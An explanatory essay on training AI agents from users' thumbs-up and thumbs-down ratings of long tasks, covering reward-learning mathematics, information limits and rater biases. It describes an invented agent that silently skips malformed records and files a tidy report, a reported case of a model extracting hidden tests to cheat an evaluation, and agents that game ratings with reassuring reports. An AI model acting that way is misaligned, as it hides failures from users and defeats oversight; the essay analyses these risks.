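# Training AI agents on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of long tasks

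## Ratings, long tasks and the basics of training on reward

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking many actions with tools. It edits files, runs commands, reads the results and picks its next action, and it can work this way for hours without anyone watching. When the work is over, some products let the user rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company behind the product can record these ratings and train the next version of the agent on them, so that it does more of what users approved and less of what they rejected. A user who comes back to a finished job after two days has read almost none of what the agent produced, whereas a user rating a chatbot's one-paragraph answer has read all of it.

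An *episode* is an agent's whole run on one task, from the request to the end of the work. It consists of *steps*, each of which is one action and what the agent observes in response. If the user intervenes partway through, the episode splits into *segments*, each running from a user message to the point where the agent reports that it has finished. A *rating* is the thumbs-up (1) or thumbs-down (0) that a user gives an episode, and the *response rate* is the share of episodes that receive a rating.

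*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, distinguishes an episode from a session, which is a continuous period of contact between user and agent. One session can hold several episodes, and one episode can stretch over several sessions. A rating button at the end of a session may therefore collect a single rating for three tasks, or for only a third of one task. The survey also distinguishes the agent from its harness, the software around the model that runs its commands, stores its notes and retries what failed. Users see only the combination of the two. A thumbs-down may result from the harness losing the agent's notes, but training will still change the model.

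### How long the tasks are

Agents now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or more, though not dependably. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. It comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies the tracker's data, gives a 50% time horizon of about 17.4 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (95% interval 8.5 to 55.1 hours). The horizon for 80% success is only about 3.1 hours. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable.

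Those tasks are tidy and scored automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts agents' success rate on the company's own research work in October at 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours and 35% for tasks that take four to eight. Naam, a critic of the longer estimates, calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% success on in-house tasks holds only up to about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment.

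All of these are hours of human work, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Episodes that actually last for days are still rare. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, takes around 45 seconds, and that even the 99.9th percentile was little more than 45 minutes in January 2026. The evidence for longer runs comes mostly from developers' own claims. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts Anthropic's claim from late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours. A two-day episode would therefore be among the longest today, and most data on how users respond to agents come from much shorter work.

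### A migration that loses data

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its data pipeline to a new system. The pipeline is the chain of programs that collects the company's records, cleans them and loads them into a database. The agent works for two days and takes 400 steps. At step 120 it finds malformed records, some with a missing date and others with text in place of a number, and writes a line of code that skips them. The line raises no warning, and the agent never mentions it again. The rest of the migration is competent, and the agent finishes with a tidy report. The user reads the report and presses thumbs-up. Nine days later, someone at the company notices that the monthly totals are too low and traces the shortfall to the skipped records.

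Suppose also that users rate only 2% of such episodes, which makes this thumbs-up a fairly precious piece of data.

The case is invented, but agents do fail this way. According to Chen and colleagues, one typical failure on long tasks is that an agent declares a half-finished job done. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

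### How training on reward works

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own actions. It treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The
probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training can change. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit among a model's actions, applies these terms to agents. An action is everything the model writes in one turn. The situation includes the history so far and the state of the environment, which the agent sees only in part. The environment's response is partly random. The *reward* $R$, the number that training tries to maximize, usually arrives once, at the end of the task.

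Nobody can compute how a user's verdict would change if one weight moved a little. Between the weights and the thumb lie two days of file operations, other people's servers and a human being. Policy-gradient methods get around this by letting the agent run through an episode of $T$ steps, waiting for the reward, and then shifting the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

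The term after the summation sign is the direction to move the weights to raise the log-probability of the action the agent took at step $t$. The factor $\eta$ sets the size of the move, and $b$ is a baseline, explained below. The probability of a whole episode is a long product of factors, some from the policy and others from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. Training therefore does not need a model of the servers or the user.

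If the baseline $b$ were zero, a thumbs-up would make every action in its episode more likely and a thumbs-down would do nothing. Training would still work in the long run, because the probability that approved actions gain has to come from other actions, but it would take a great many episodes. It is better to set $b$ to the reward expected beforehand. The difference $A = R - b$, called the *advantage*, is how much better the episode turned out than expected. If 80% of the migrations that users rate get a thumbs-up, then with $b = 0.8$ a thumbs-up has an advantage of 0.2 and a thumbs-down has an advantage of −0.8, so the rarer thumbs-down counts four times as much.

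Subtracting the baseline does not bias the result. The probabilities of all possible actions in a situation add up to one, whatever the weights are, so the gradients of their logarithms average to zero over the policy's own choices, and they still do when multiplied by a constant $b$. The baseline makes individual updates vary less, so a developer needs fewer episodes to estimate which way to change the weights.

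In the migration, the thumbs-up gives all 400 steps the same advantage of 0.2, including step 120, so the update makes the agent slightly more likely to drop malformed records the next time it encounters them. This happens even though the mathematics is correct.

It would be better to give each step its own advantage. The textbook definition, which Zhang also uses, is $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, the expected reward after the agent takes the action minus the expected reward just before. Both expectations have to be estimated, for instance with a *critic*, a model that reads an episode and predicts its success. The OpenHands project built one for coding agents. But even a perfect estimate would not solve the problem in the migration example if the reward were still the user's rating. Silently dropping the records at step 120 may well have increased the chance of a thumbs-up. The step would score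 badly only if the reward accounted for the lost records.

### Comparing several attempts

The baseline itself has to come from somewhere. One option is to train a second model to predict the reward. A cheaper one, which has become common for language models, is to let the policy attempt the same task several times and to compare the attempts with one another. The best-known method of this kind is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For a group of $G$ attempts, the advantage of attempt $i$ is, in the form that Zhang gives,

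$$\hat{A}_i = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(\tau_j),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the record of that attempt. If six of eight attempts at a bug fix succeed, the mean is 0.75, each success gets 0.25 and each failure −0.75. Because all eight attempts faced the same bug, its difficulty cancels out. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model this way on mathematical problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same procedure seems impractical for users' ratings of long tasks. The company in the example wants its pipeline migrated only once. Running a group of eight attempts would take sixteen days of agent time, and a user would have to inspect eight finished migrations, seven of which would be of no use. The baseline for a rating therefore has to come from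 other users' episodes, but those tasks differ in difficulty, and some users press thumbs-up more readily than others.

### Where the reward comes from

The formulas above are indifferent to the origin of $R$. Developers have three main sources for it.

The first is an automatic check, such as a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the correct one). Checks cost little, give their result at once and can score the same task a thousand times. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where such checks exist, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it is in much office work. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*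 (2026) points out that people may not agree on whether a task was done well even after it is finished.

A check also covers only what its writer thought of. A test that counted the records before and after the migration would have caught the loss at step 120, but only if someone had thought to write it. A capable model may also find ways to pass a check without doing the work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Because this was an evaluation, the cheating only distorted a measurement. During training, the same behaviour would have earned reward, and the update would have made it more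 frequent. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*.

Paid annotators are the older source of feedback. They compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and its predictions then serve as the reward for training the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the method in 2022. The answers in that kind of training ran to about 500 tokens (word fragments), whereas Zhang puts an agent's episode at 100,000 to a million. An annotator can read two short answers in a few minutes but would need days to compare two data migrations properly. The annotator would also need knowledge of the company's data that an outsider does not have, and would lose nothing by getting the comparison wrong.

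Users' own ratings avoid the worst of these problems. The tasks are the ones people actually bring, in their real proportions, and nobody has to build a replica of the company's servers. The rater also has a stake in the result, since the company will go on running the pipeline after the agent has stopped. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the coding model of the software company Cursor on the behaviour of its live users. It argues that developers can simulate a computer quite faithfully, but that the person directing the work is much harder to simulate, and any model of that person introduces errors. Training with real users avoids those errors because it doesn't need such a model.

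Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks. They also expect it to become clearer, because users will judge complete outcomes, whereas today they judge single edits. The first prediction seems safe. The second depends on whether users examine the outcome itself or only the agent's account of it, and in the example the user examined only the account.

The migration shows four difficulties in using such ratings. Ratings are sparse. At a response rate of 2%, ten thousand migrations, or twenty thousand days of agent work, yield only two hundred ratings. They are delayed, since the user rates the work two days after the first step, and the fact that should have determined the rating emerges nine days after that. They are noisy, because a thumbs-up for a pipeline that loses records looks the same in the training data as a thumbs-up for one that works.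 They are also hard to attribute. If the user had found the loss in time and pressed thumbs-down, that single 0 would have counted equally against all 400 steps, with nothing to single out step 120.

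## Estimating how much a set of ratings can teach

Before writing any training code, a developer can estimate how much an agent could learn from a set of ratings using four numbers: how many episodes the product will run, what share of them users will rate, how often the agent's work is good, and how often users get the rating wrong. Rough guesses are good enough because ratings that fall short of what training needs tend to do so by a wide margin.

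### Bits per rating

Information theory measures what an answer teaches in bits. One bit is what a yes-or-no answer teaches when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If a fraction $p$ of ratings are thumbs-up, a rating carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 at $p=0.5$ and falls towards zero at either end, since an answer that everyone could have predicted teaches nothing. If 90% of an agent's work is good and users always judge it correctly, a rating carries about 0.47 bits. The average hides a lopsided split: each thumbs-down is worth 3.3 bits, and each of the nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down is worth 0.15.

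Wrong ratings remove more information than their number suggests. Suppose 90% of the work is good and users flip 20% of ratings at random, regardless of quality. Thumbs-up then make up 74% of the ratings ($0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2$). The entropy of the ratings rises from $H(0.9)$, or 0.47 bits, to $H(0.74)$, or 0.83 bits, but 0.72 of those bits, $H(0.2)$, only describe which ratings were flipped. That leaves roughly 0.10 bits about the quality of the work, so the flips have removed more than three quarters of the information.

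At a 2% response rate, 10,000 episodes yield 200 ratings, which carry 94 bits if they are all correct and 21 bits with the flips. Identifying one step out of 400 takes $\log_2 400$, or 8.6 bits. Even a perfectly efficient learner would therefore need at least 83 of the noisy ratings to identify the bad step in the data migration, and all 83 would have to come from episodes in which the same mistake was possible.

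These figures assume that a missing rating carries no information. If unhappy users are more likely to leave a rating than happy ones, a missing rating is weak evidence of good work, and the share of thumbs-up among the ratings no longer matches the share of good work among the episodes.

By this formula, a rating also carries more information when a task is hard enough that the outcome is in doubt. If ratings are flipped 20% of the time, each one carries 0.28 bits when the agent succeeds half the time, more than two and a half times as much as when it succeeds 90% of the time. Developers cannot choose what users ask for, but they can focus on collecting ratings for tasks with uncertain outcomes.

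### Ratings needed to settle one decision

Bits are an awkward unit for planning. It is more useful to ask how many ratings would settle one concrete question, such as whether the agent should stop and ask when it meets malformed records or log them and carry on. The developer gives each version of the agent to a separate group of users, called an arm, and compares the ratings. Suppose one version truly succeeds 80% of the time and the other 85%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of announcing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and requires an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real (the power). Each arm then needs

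$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times 0.2875}{0.0025}\approx 900$$

rated episodes. With 20% flips, the success rates of 80% and 85% turn into thumbs-up rates of 68% and 71%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, the variance rises by almost half, and $n$ goes up to about 3,700. At a 2% response rate, the developer has to run about 45,000 episodes per arm with correct ratings and about 185,000 with the flipped ones.

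The table below repeats these calculations for other flip rates, with a response rate of 2% throughout. The information columns assume that 90% of the work is good, and the sample sizes are for the change from 80% to 85%.

| Ratings flipped | Bits per rating | Bits from 10,000 episodes | Rated episodes per arm | All episodes per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 94 | 900 | 45,000 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 42 | 1,800 | 89,000 |
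| 20% | 0.10 | 21 | 3,700 | 185,000 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 9 | 9,100 | 457,000 |

If each episode is a two-day migration, the two arms in the 20% row total about 2,000 years of agent time. Agents run in parallel, so the developer is limited by its number of customers rather than by time.

The size of the effect matters most in the formula because it is squared. With correct ratings, detecting a jump from 80% to 90% takes only about 200 rated episodes per arm, while detecting a one-point gain takes about 24,600, or 1.2 million episodes at the same response rate. The calculation can also be run backwards to find what a fixed number of episodes can detect. A product that can run 10,000 episodes per arm collects 200 ratings in each. If 20% of those ratings are flipped, that is slightly too few to distinguish, at the usual standard, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time from one that never fails.

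These estimates rest on assumptions that tend to favour the developer. The formula treats ratings as independent, but ratings from the same customer resemble one another. If each customer rates five episodes and the correlation between their ratings is 0.3, the developer needs 2.2 times as many ratings. The formula also covers only one comparison, chosen in advance. A developer who tests twenty useless changes at the 5% level should expect one of them to look like a success.

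The assumption most likely to fail is that users in both arms make the same errors at the same rate. If the second version writes more reassuring reports but does no better work, its share of thumbs-up will still rise, and a larger sample will only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Corrections for flipped ratings can help only if someone has measured how the errors differ between the arms.

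The calculation is too strict in one respect, because training doesn't require statistical significance. A small change in a direction that is probably right helps on average, and many such changes can add up to real progress. With 100 ratings in each arm, choosing the version with more thumbs-up picks the better one 82% of the time, or 68% if 20% of ratings are flipped. But this comparison assumes that the developer knows in advance which behaviour is at issue, which nobody knows in training.

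### Why longer episodes need more ratings

Training has to find the behaviour that mattered among everything else the agent did. Let $z_t$ stand for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, so that an episode with advantage $A$ moves the weights in proportion to $A\sum_t z_t$. Given everything before step $t$, $z_t$ averages zero, which is also why the baseline introduced no bias. The contributions of different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and their squares add up:

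$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}z_t\Bigr\|^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|z_t\|^2=Tv,$$

where $v$ is the typical squared size of one contribution. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the advantage, the noise in one episode's update has a squared size of about $\sigma^2Tv$, and averaging over $N$ episodes reduces this to $\sigma^2Tv/N$. Now suppose that only step $k$ affects the rating. The expected update is then $\mathbb{E}[A\,z_k]$, which does not grow with $T$ at all. To keep the same ratio of signal to noise in an episode ten times as long, the developer needs ten times as many rated episodes.

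In a simplified case, a single weight governs the same choice at every step, between logging an oddity and silently working around it, and the agent picks each option half the time. The choice matters only at step 120, where logging raises the success rate from 80% to 85%. If step 120 were the entire episode, finding the right direction to adjust the weight would take about 1,800 correctly rated episodes at the standard used above, the same as two arms of 900. With the other 399 steps included, it would take about 725,000 correctly rated episodes, which requires running about 36 million episodes at a 2% response rate.

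Each of those episodes also takes longer to run. If the number of episodes and the running time of each both grow in proportion to task length, total agent time grows with the square of the length.

The proportional rule has exceptions, some of which reduce the number of ratings needed. Suppose the choice between logging and hiding matters a little at $m$ steps. As long as the effects are small, their contributions to the signal add up, and the number of episodes needed grows as $T/m^2$. Twenty such steps among the 400 would cancel the penalty for length. If a habit matters at a fixed share of all steps, longer episodes need fewer ratings, because each one contains more instances of the habit. Ratings of whole episodes should therefore teach general habits, such as running the tests or reporting what was left out, far sooner than they teach the right answer to a decision that comes up once.

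Some steps also involve little real choice. When the agent is 99% sure of its action, the step adds about a twenty-fifth of the noise of a choice between two equally likely actions, so an episode with 400 steps may behave like one with 40. But if the agent almost never tries the better action at the pivotal step, that step contributes hardly any signal, and the number of episodes needed rises again.

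The rule also assumes that updates from different steps change the same weights. If the update from writing a database query left the weights for handling malformed records untouched, its noise could not obscure what the agent should learn from step 120, though it would still change other behaviour at random. A language model uses one set of weights for everything, but its updates can differ in billions of directions, so real agents presumably fall somewhere between full interference and none. Proportional growth is therefore only a planning assumption.

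Surveys of the research are consistent with the direction of the effect. Zhang describes giving every token the same advantage as a crude approximation that works for shorter episodes, and contrasts these with the episodes of agents fixing software bugs, which averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one set-up. Chen and colleagues reviewed 1,547 papers and found that signals based only on the outcome become less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. Methods that divide a rating among the steps of an episode are meant to remove the noise derived above.

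### What theory promises for feedback at the end

The argument so far covers only one algorithm, the plain policy gradient. A better algorithm might need far fewer ratings. Theoretical results on how few are more encouraging than the figure of 36 million episodes above, but they assume conditions that a deployed agent doesn't meet.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study a learner that has a limited set of situations and actions and sees only the sum of its step rewards when the episode ends. This is like working out the prices in a shop from receipts that list the items but give only the total. With enough receipts containing different combinations of the same items, ordinary least-squares regression recovers the individual prices. Their main algorithm does this while also learning how the environment responds. With $S$ situations, $A$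 actions, $H$ steps and $K$ episodes, its total shortfall against the best possible policy (its *regret*) grows no faster than about $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks as ratings accumulate, and the bound grows polynomially with episode length.

They also warn that the number of episodes the plain policy gradient needs can grow exponentially with $H$ when good behaviour is hard to find by chance. For example, if success requires the right choice between two options at each of 20 steps, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts and gets no useful signal until its first success.

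The receipts help only because the same items appear on many of them. An agent's situation includes its whole history, so after a few steps the agent is in a situation that no other episode has reached. A thumbs-up also isn't a sum of scores for individual steps. In the migration, 399 sound steps do not make up for the one that loses data.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, drop the sum and come closest to a thumbs rating. Their learner receives one binary label per episode. The probability of a 1 is

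$$P(y=1\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\phi(\tau)}},$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of $d$ features of the whole episode $\tau$, and $w$ holds the unknown weights that raters attach to them. The learner estimates $w$ from past labels and then chooses a policy optimistically, giving extra credit to behaviour whose value is still uncertain. Its regret over $N$ episodes grows as $\sqrt N$, so halving the average shortfall takes four times as many labels. The constants in front are worse than with step rewards and include extra factors for the length of the episode and the number of situations.

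They also include the square root of a quantity $\kappa$ that measures how predictable the labels can get. $\kappa$ is 4 when every episode has an even chance of a thumbs-up, at least 11 if some episodes have a 90% chance, and at least 101 if some have a 99% chance. As in the entropy calculation, an agent learns more slowly from predictable ratings.

The guarantee again requires a finite list of situations, and the learner must also know $\phi$, the features on which the verdict depends. Nobody has a list of those features for a two-day migration. One can view a reward model as an attempt to learn them, but then the ratings must provide enough information to learn both the features and the weights. The theory also assumes that the learner gets a label after every episode, not after one in fifty.

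A developer with a store of old rated episodes is in a different position, because the agent has finished exploring and the data are fixed. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step*, ask how much worse off such a developer is with outcome labels than with a label on every step. They answer that the difference is at most polynomial in the number of steps, and suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Their method splits the episodes in two, fits step rewards to the totals in one half, fills in those rewards in the other half, and hands the result to any algorithm that expects step labels. From $n$ episodes, the error in estimating how good a policy is has the order of

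$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $C$ is the largest factor by which the new policy reaches some situation and action more often than the old policy did.

Totals suffice, which is surprising because a model could overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount without changing the total. The proof relies on many different histories passing through the same situation. If the model's errors before that situation varied between histories, no fixed error afterwards could cancel them all, so some totals would be wrong.

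This condition fails for a language model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a model writes token by token and each situation contains everything written before, $C$ becomes the corresponding ratio for entire episodes. That ratio grows very quickly with episode length. If training makes the agent 5% more likely to take the action it took at each of 400 steps, the whole episode becomes about 300 million times as likely. Even with a modest $C$, the polynomial bound is large, because the number of episodes grows as $H^3$, a factor of 64 million at 400 steps. The bound is an upper limit on what a developer might need, not a forecast, and Jia and colleagues leave removing such factors to later work.

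In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) return to the agent that gathers its own data and prove a similar result for very large sets of situations. Their algorithm needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how widely the situations that different policies visit are spread out. Under these conditions, learning from outcomes alone takes roughly $H$ times as many episodes as learning from a reward at every step.

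They also show that learning from only the total reward can take far more episodes in other problems. They construct a family of problems with only two steps, known dynamics and rewards that depend on $d$ unknown numbers. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Any learner that sees only the total needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$, because the problem becomes as hard as a known search problem in which nearly every attempt earns the same reward. The proportional rule of the previous subsection would not have predicted this, since two steps is about as short as an episode can be.

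Chen, Jia and colleagues also show that the usual practice of training a reward model before the policy can fail. In the worst case, the agent's own behaviour never produces the data that would correct the reward model, no matter how many episodes it runs. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together and by exploring deliberately. It follows the current policy for some number of steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy, which may take an arbitrary action at every remaining step. This can be done in a simulator, but a customer whose production database is halfway through a migration will not allow it.

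### Information per unit of computing

The information is also scarce relative to the computation needed to get it. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument about reinforcement learning in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and each token provides up to 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits for most of the training. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model has to write out an entire attempt before it learns at most one bit, so the maximum per token falls as tasks get longer. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, it is 0.0001 bits. For a million tokens, which Ord considers a reasonable guess for agent tasks that take a human about an hour and a half, it is a millionth of a bit.

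Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a higher limit does not guarantee more learning. Knowing whether the task succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. A score for partial success could carry more than one bit. He guesses that the low rate of information narrows what models learn, so reinforcement learning makes them very good at what they practise but improves them little elsewhere.

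*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tests the basic contrast in a toy experiment. A learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs about $n^{0.89}$ guesses to find the one correct answer among $n$, whereas a single labelled example would identify it. But the toy learner starts out knowing nothing. A pre-trained model that already ranks the right action among its top few needs far less feedback, and several replies to Ord depend on this difference.

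Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* supports his count but weakens the pessimistic reading of it. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on to them. For reinforcement learning on mathematics, even the smallest add-on did as well as training the full model, as one would expect if each episode delivers about one bit and there is little to store. Yet this kind of training substantially improves models' reasoning, so a few bits can evidently have a large effect when they select among abilities the model already learned in pre-training.

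*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) raises a more direct objection. It accepts the naive arithmetic and adds that generating text token by token takes more compute than processing existing text. But counting bits per token implies that training on the model's successful attempts as ordinary text, which provides a training signal at every token, should easily beat the policy gradient, and it doesn't. The count probably goes wrong because the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is that the attempt succeeded.

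Evidence on how performance grows with computing is limited. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published benchmark results that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that the data behind such estimates are sparse, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Later results also do not support the most pessimistic reading. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% success rate on the hour-and-a-half tasks in Ord's essay, and METR estimated that the best model of April 2026 could reach the same rate on tasks of about 17 hours. Developers do not publish how much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

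User ratings provide even less information. With a 2% response rate and 20% of ratings flipped, an average episode yields about 0.002 bits, so a developer needs some 480 episodes for one bit. At a million tokens each, that is roughly half a billion tokens per bit. Ord's comparison counts those tokens as a training cost, but here the agent would have generated them anyway to do a customer's work. The developer pays only for a training pass over the rated 2%, and processing existing text costs less than generating it. This saving depends on the model in training still being close to the one that did the work. If a rating depends on a fault discovered nine days later, the model may have changed too much by the time the rating arrives.

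## How users misjudge long pieces of work

Users' mistakes about long tasks have causes, many of which an agent can influence, such as the tone of its last message or how many of the problems along the way the user sees. Training on the resulting ratings pushes the agent towards whatever causes the mistakes. Ratings flipped at random, by contrast, slow training down but do not change its direction. Even careful and honest users make these mistakes, because a rating can reflect their sincere opinion of the work when that opinion is wrong.

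### Biases in reactions to chat replies

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained separate models to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a thumbs-up emoji, and noticed that training on thumbs data biased these models in four ways. The users were rating single chat replies, typically 50 to 65 tokens long, not agent tasks. Nie and colleagues call the study small-scale and do not say how large any of the biases is.

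Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early reply that asked for clarification, and reacted instead to the concrete answer at the end. The prediction models therefore learned to favor long answers over clarifying questions. In the data migration, the agent's best move at step 120 is to stop and ask what should happen to the malformed records, but users tend to leave such messages unrated. If the user gives one rating for the whole episode, the question still gets little credit, because it interrupts the user and adds nothing visible to the finished pipeline.

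Thumbs-up also clustered at the end of conversations, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, and the models learned to reward flattery. The friendly words appeared where users pressed the button, but they need not have caused anyone to press it. An agent's closing report also comes at the end, so a warm and tidy one may get the credit for two days of file operations.

The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varied with what people were using the product for, such as romantic role-play or generating images. This variation misleads a developer who compares ratings across tasks, even if no user has made an error. Suppose users approve 90% of small bug fixes and 60% of migrations, and rate equally many of each. Given one approved task and one rejected task, someone who knows only their types, and guesses at random when the types match, will pick the approved one 70% of the time.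 A model trained to predict ratings can do equally well without learning anything about the quality of the work.

Finally, the prediction models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply. This is only indirect evidence about people. The same pattern would arise if users carried their mood from one reply to the next, or if good conversations tended to contain good replies. If mood does carry over, an agent that crashed on the first morning of the migration could get a thumbs-down for a flawless result.

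People also differ in how they use rating scales. In *MemUse* (2026), a study of an AI diary companion, 40 people rated 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7. Nine of them gave nearly the same rating every time, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis of satisfaction. Similarly, if a user always presses thumbs-up, their ratings can't be used to tell good sessions from bad ones.

Careful readers disagree too. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of chat replies. Training a reward model on pairs where all three agreed raised its accuracy on other unanimous pairs from 66.8% to 70.9%, but its accuracy at predicting the label of one annotator picked at random stayed at 59.0%. Those annotators could compare two short texts directly, while someone judging a two-day migration has to rely on a report and their memory of the work.

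### What people remember of a long job

According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. Its length hardly affects their judgement, an effect psychologists call *duration neglect*.

Both ideas come from experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and Donald Redelmeier. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes one in which people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. Later they did the same again, but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, though less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

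Fredrickson and Kahneman also showed people short, plotless film clips and had them report their feelings continuously with a slider. *From Experience to Memory* recounts that the peak and the final moments best predicted their overall ratings. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, participants completed a mentally demanding task, which is a little closer to office work. Their later ratings of the total effort depended on the average, peak and end of what they had reported during the task, but the actual total did not predict them. Patients' memories of pain during a colonoscopy follow much the same pattern.

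Applying this rule to agents is conjecture. A user experiences the migration only through a few moments of contact, perhaps an alarming error message on the first afternoon, a question the next morning, and the closing report. If the rule holds, the rating would depend on the error message and the report, and a migration that took three days would get about the same rating as one that took two. Ratings would then give the agent little reason to work faster.

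The rule may not carry over to ratings of long tasks. The experiments measured how people felt, whereas a rating is supposed to measure the quality of the work. A user who was asleep during steps 200 to 300 also had no feelings about them. In addition, the rule seems to apply only when feelings are strong. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarizes research on ordinary days in three national samples, where the average feeling, weighted by time, best predicted how people judged the day, and how the day ended hardly mattered. Waiting for a data migration is presumably more like an ordinary day than like holding a hand in cold water.

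According to the same article, the peak-end rule stops applying somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event. After that, people rely less on the details of the event and more on what they know about events of that kind. A rating given minutes after the closing report falls well within the period when the peak and end matter most. So if the effect exists for agents at all, users are usually asked for ratings at a bad time.

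### Misjudging one's own gain

Users often give a thumbs-up because they think the agent saved them work, and they can be badly wrong about that even when they were present throughout. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial they ran at METR with 16 software developers and 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

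Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had done so by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Their initial estimate was off by more than forty points, and months of experience moved it by only four. Lower standards are unlikely to explain the difference, because other developers reviewed most of the work and the projects have strict standards for accepting it.

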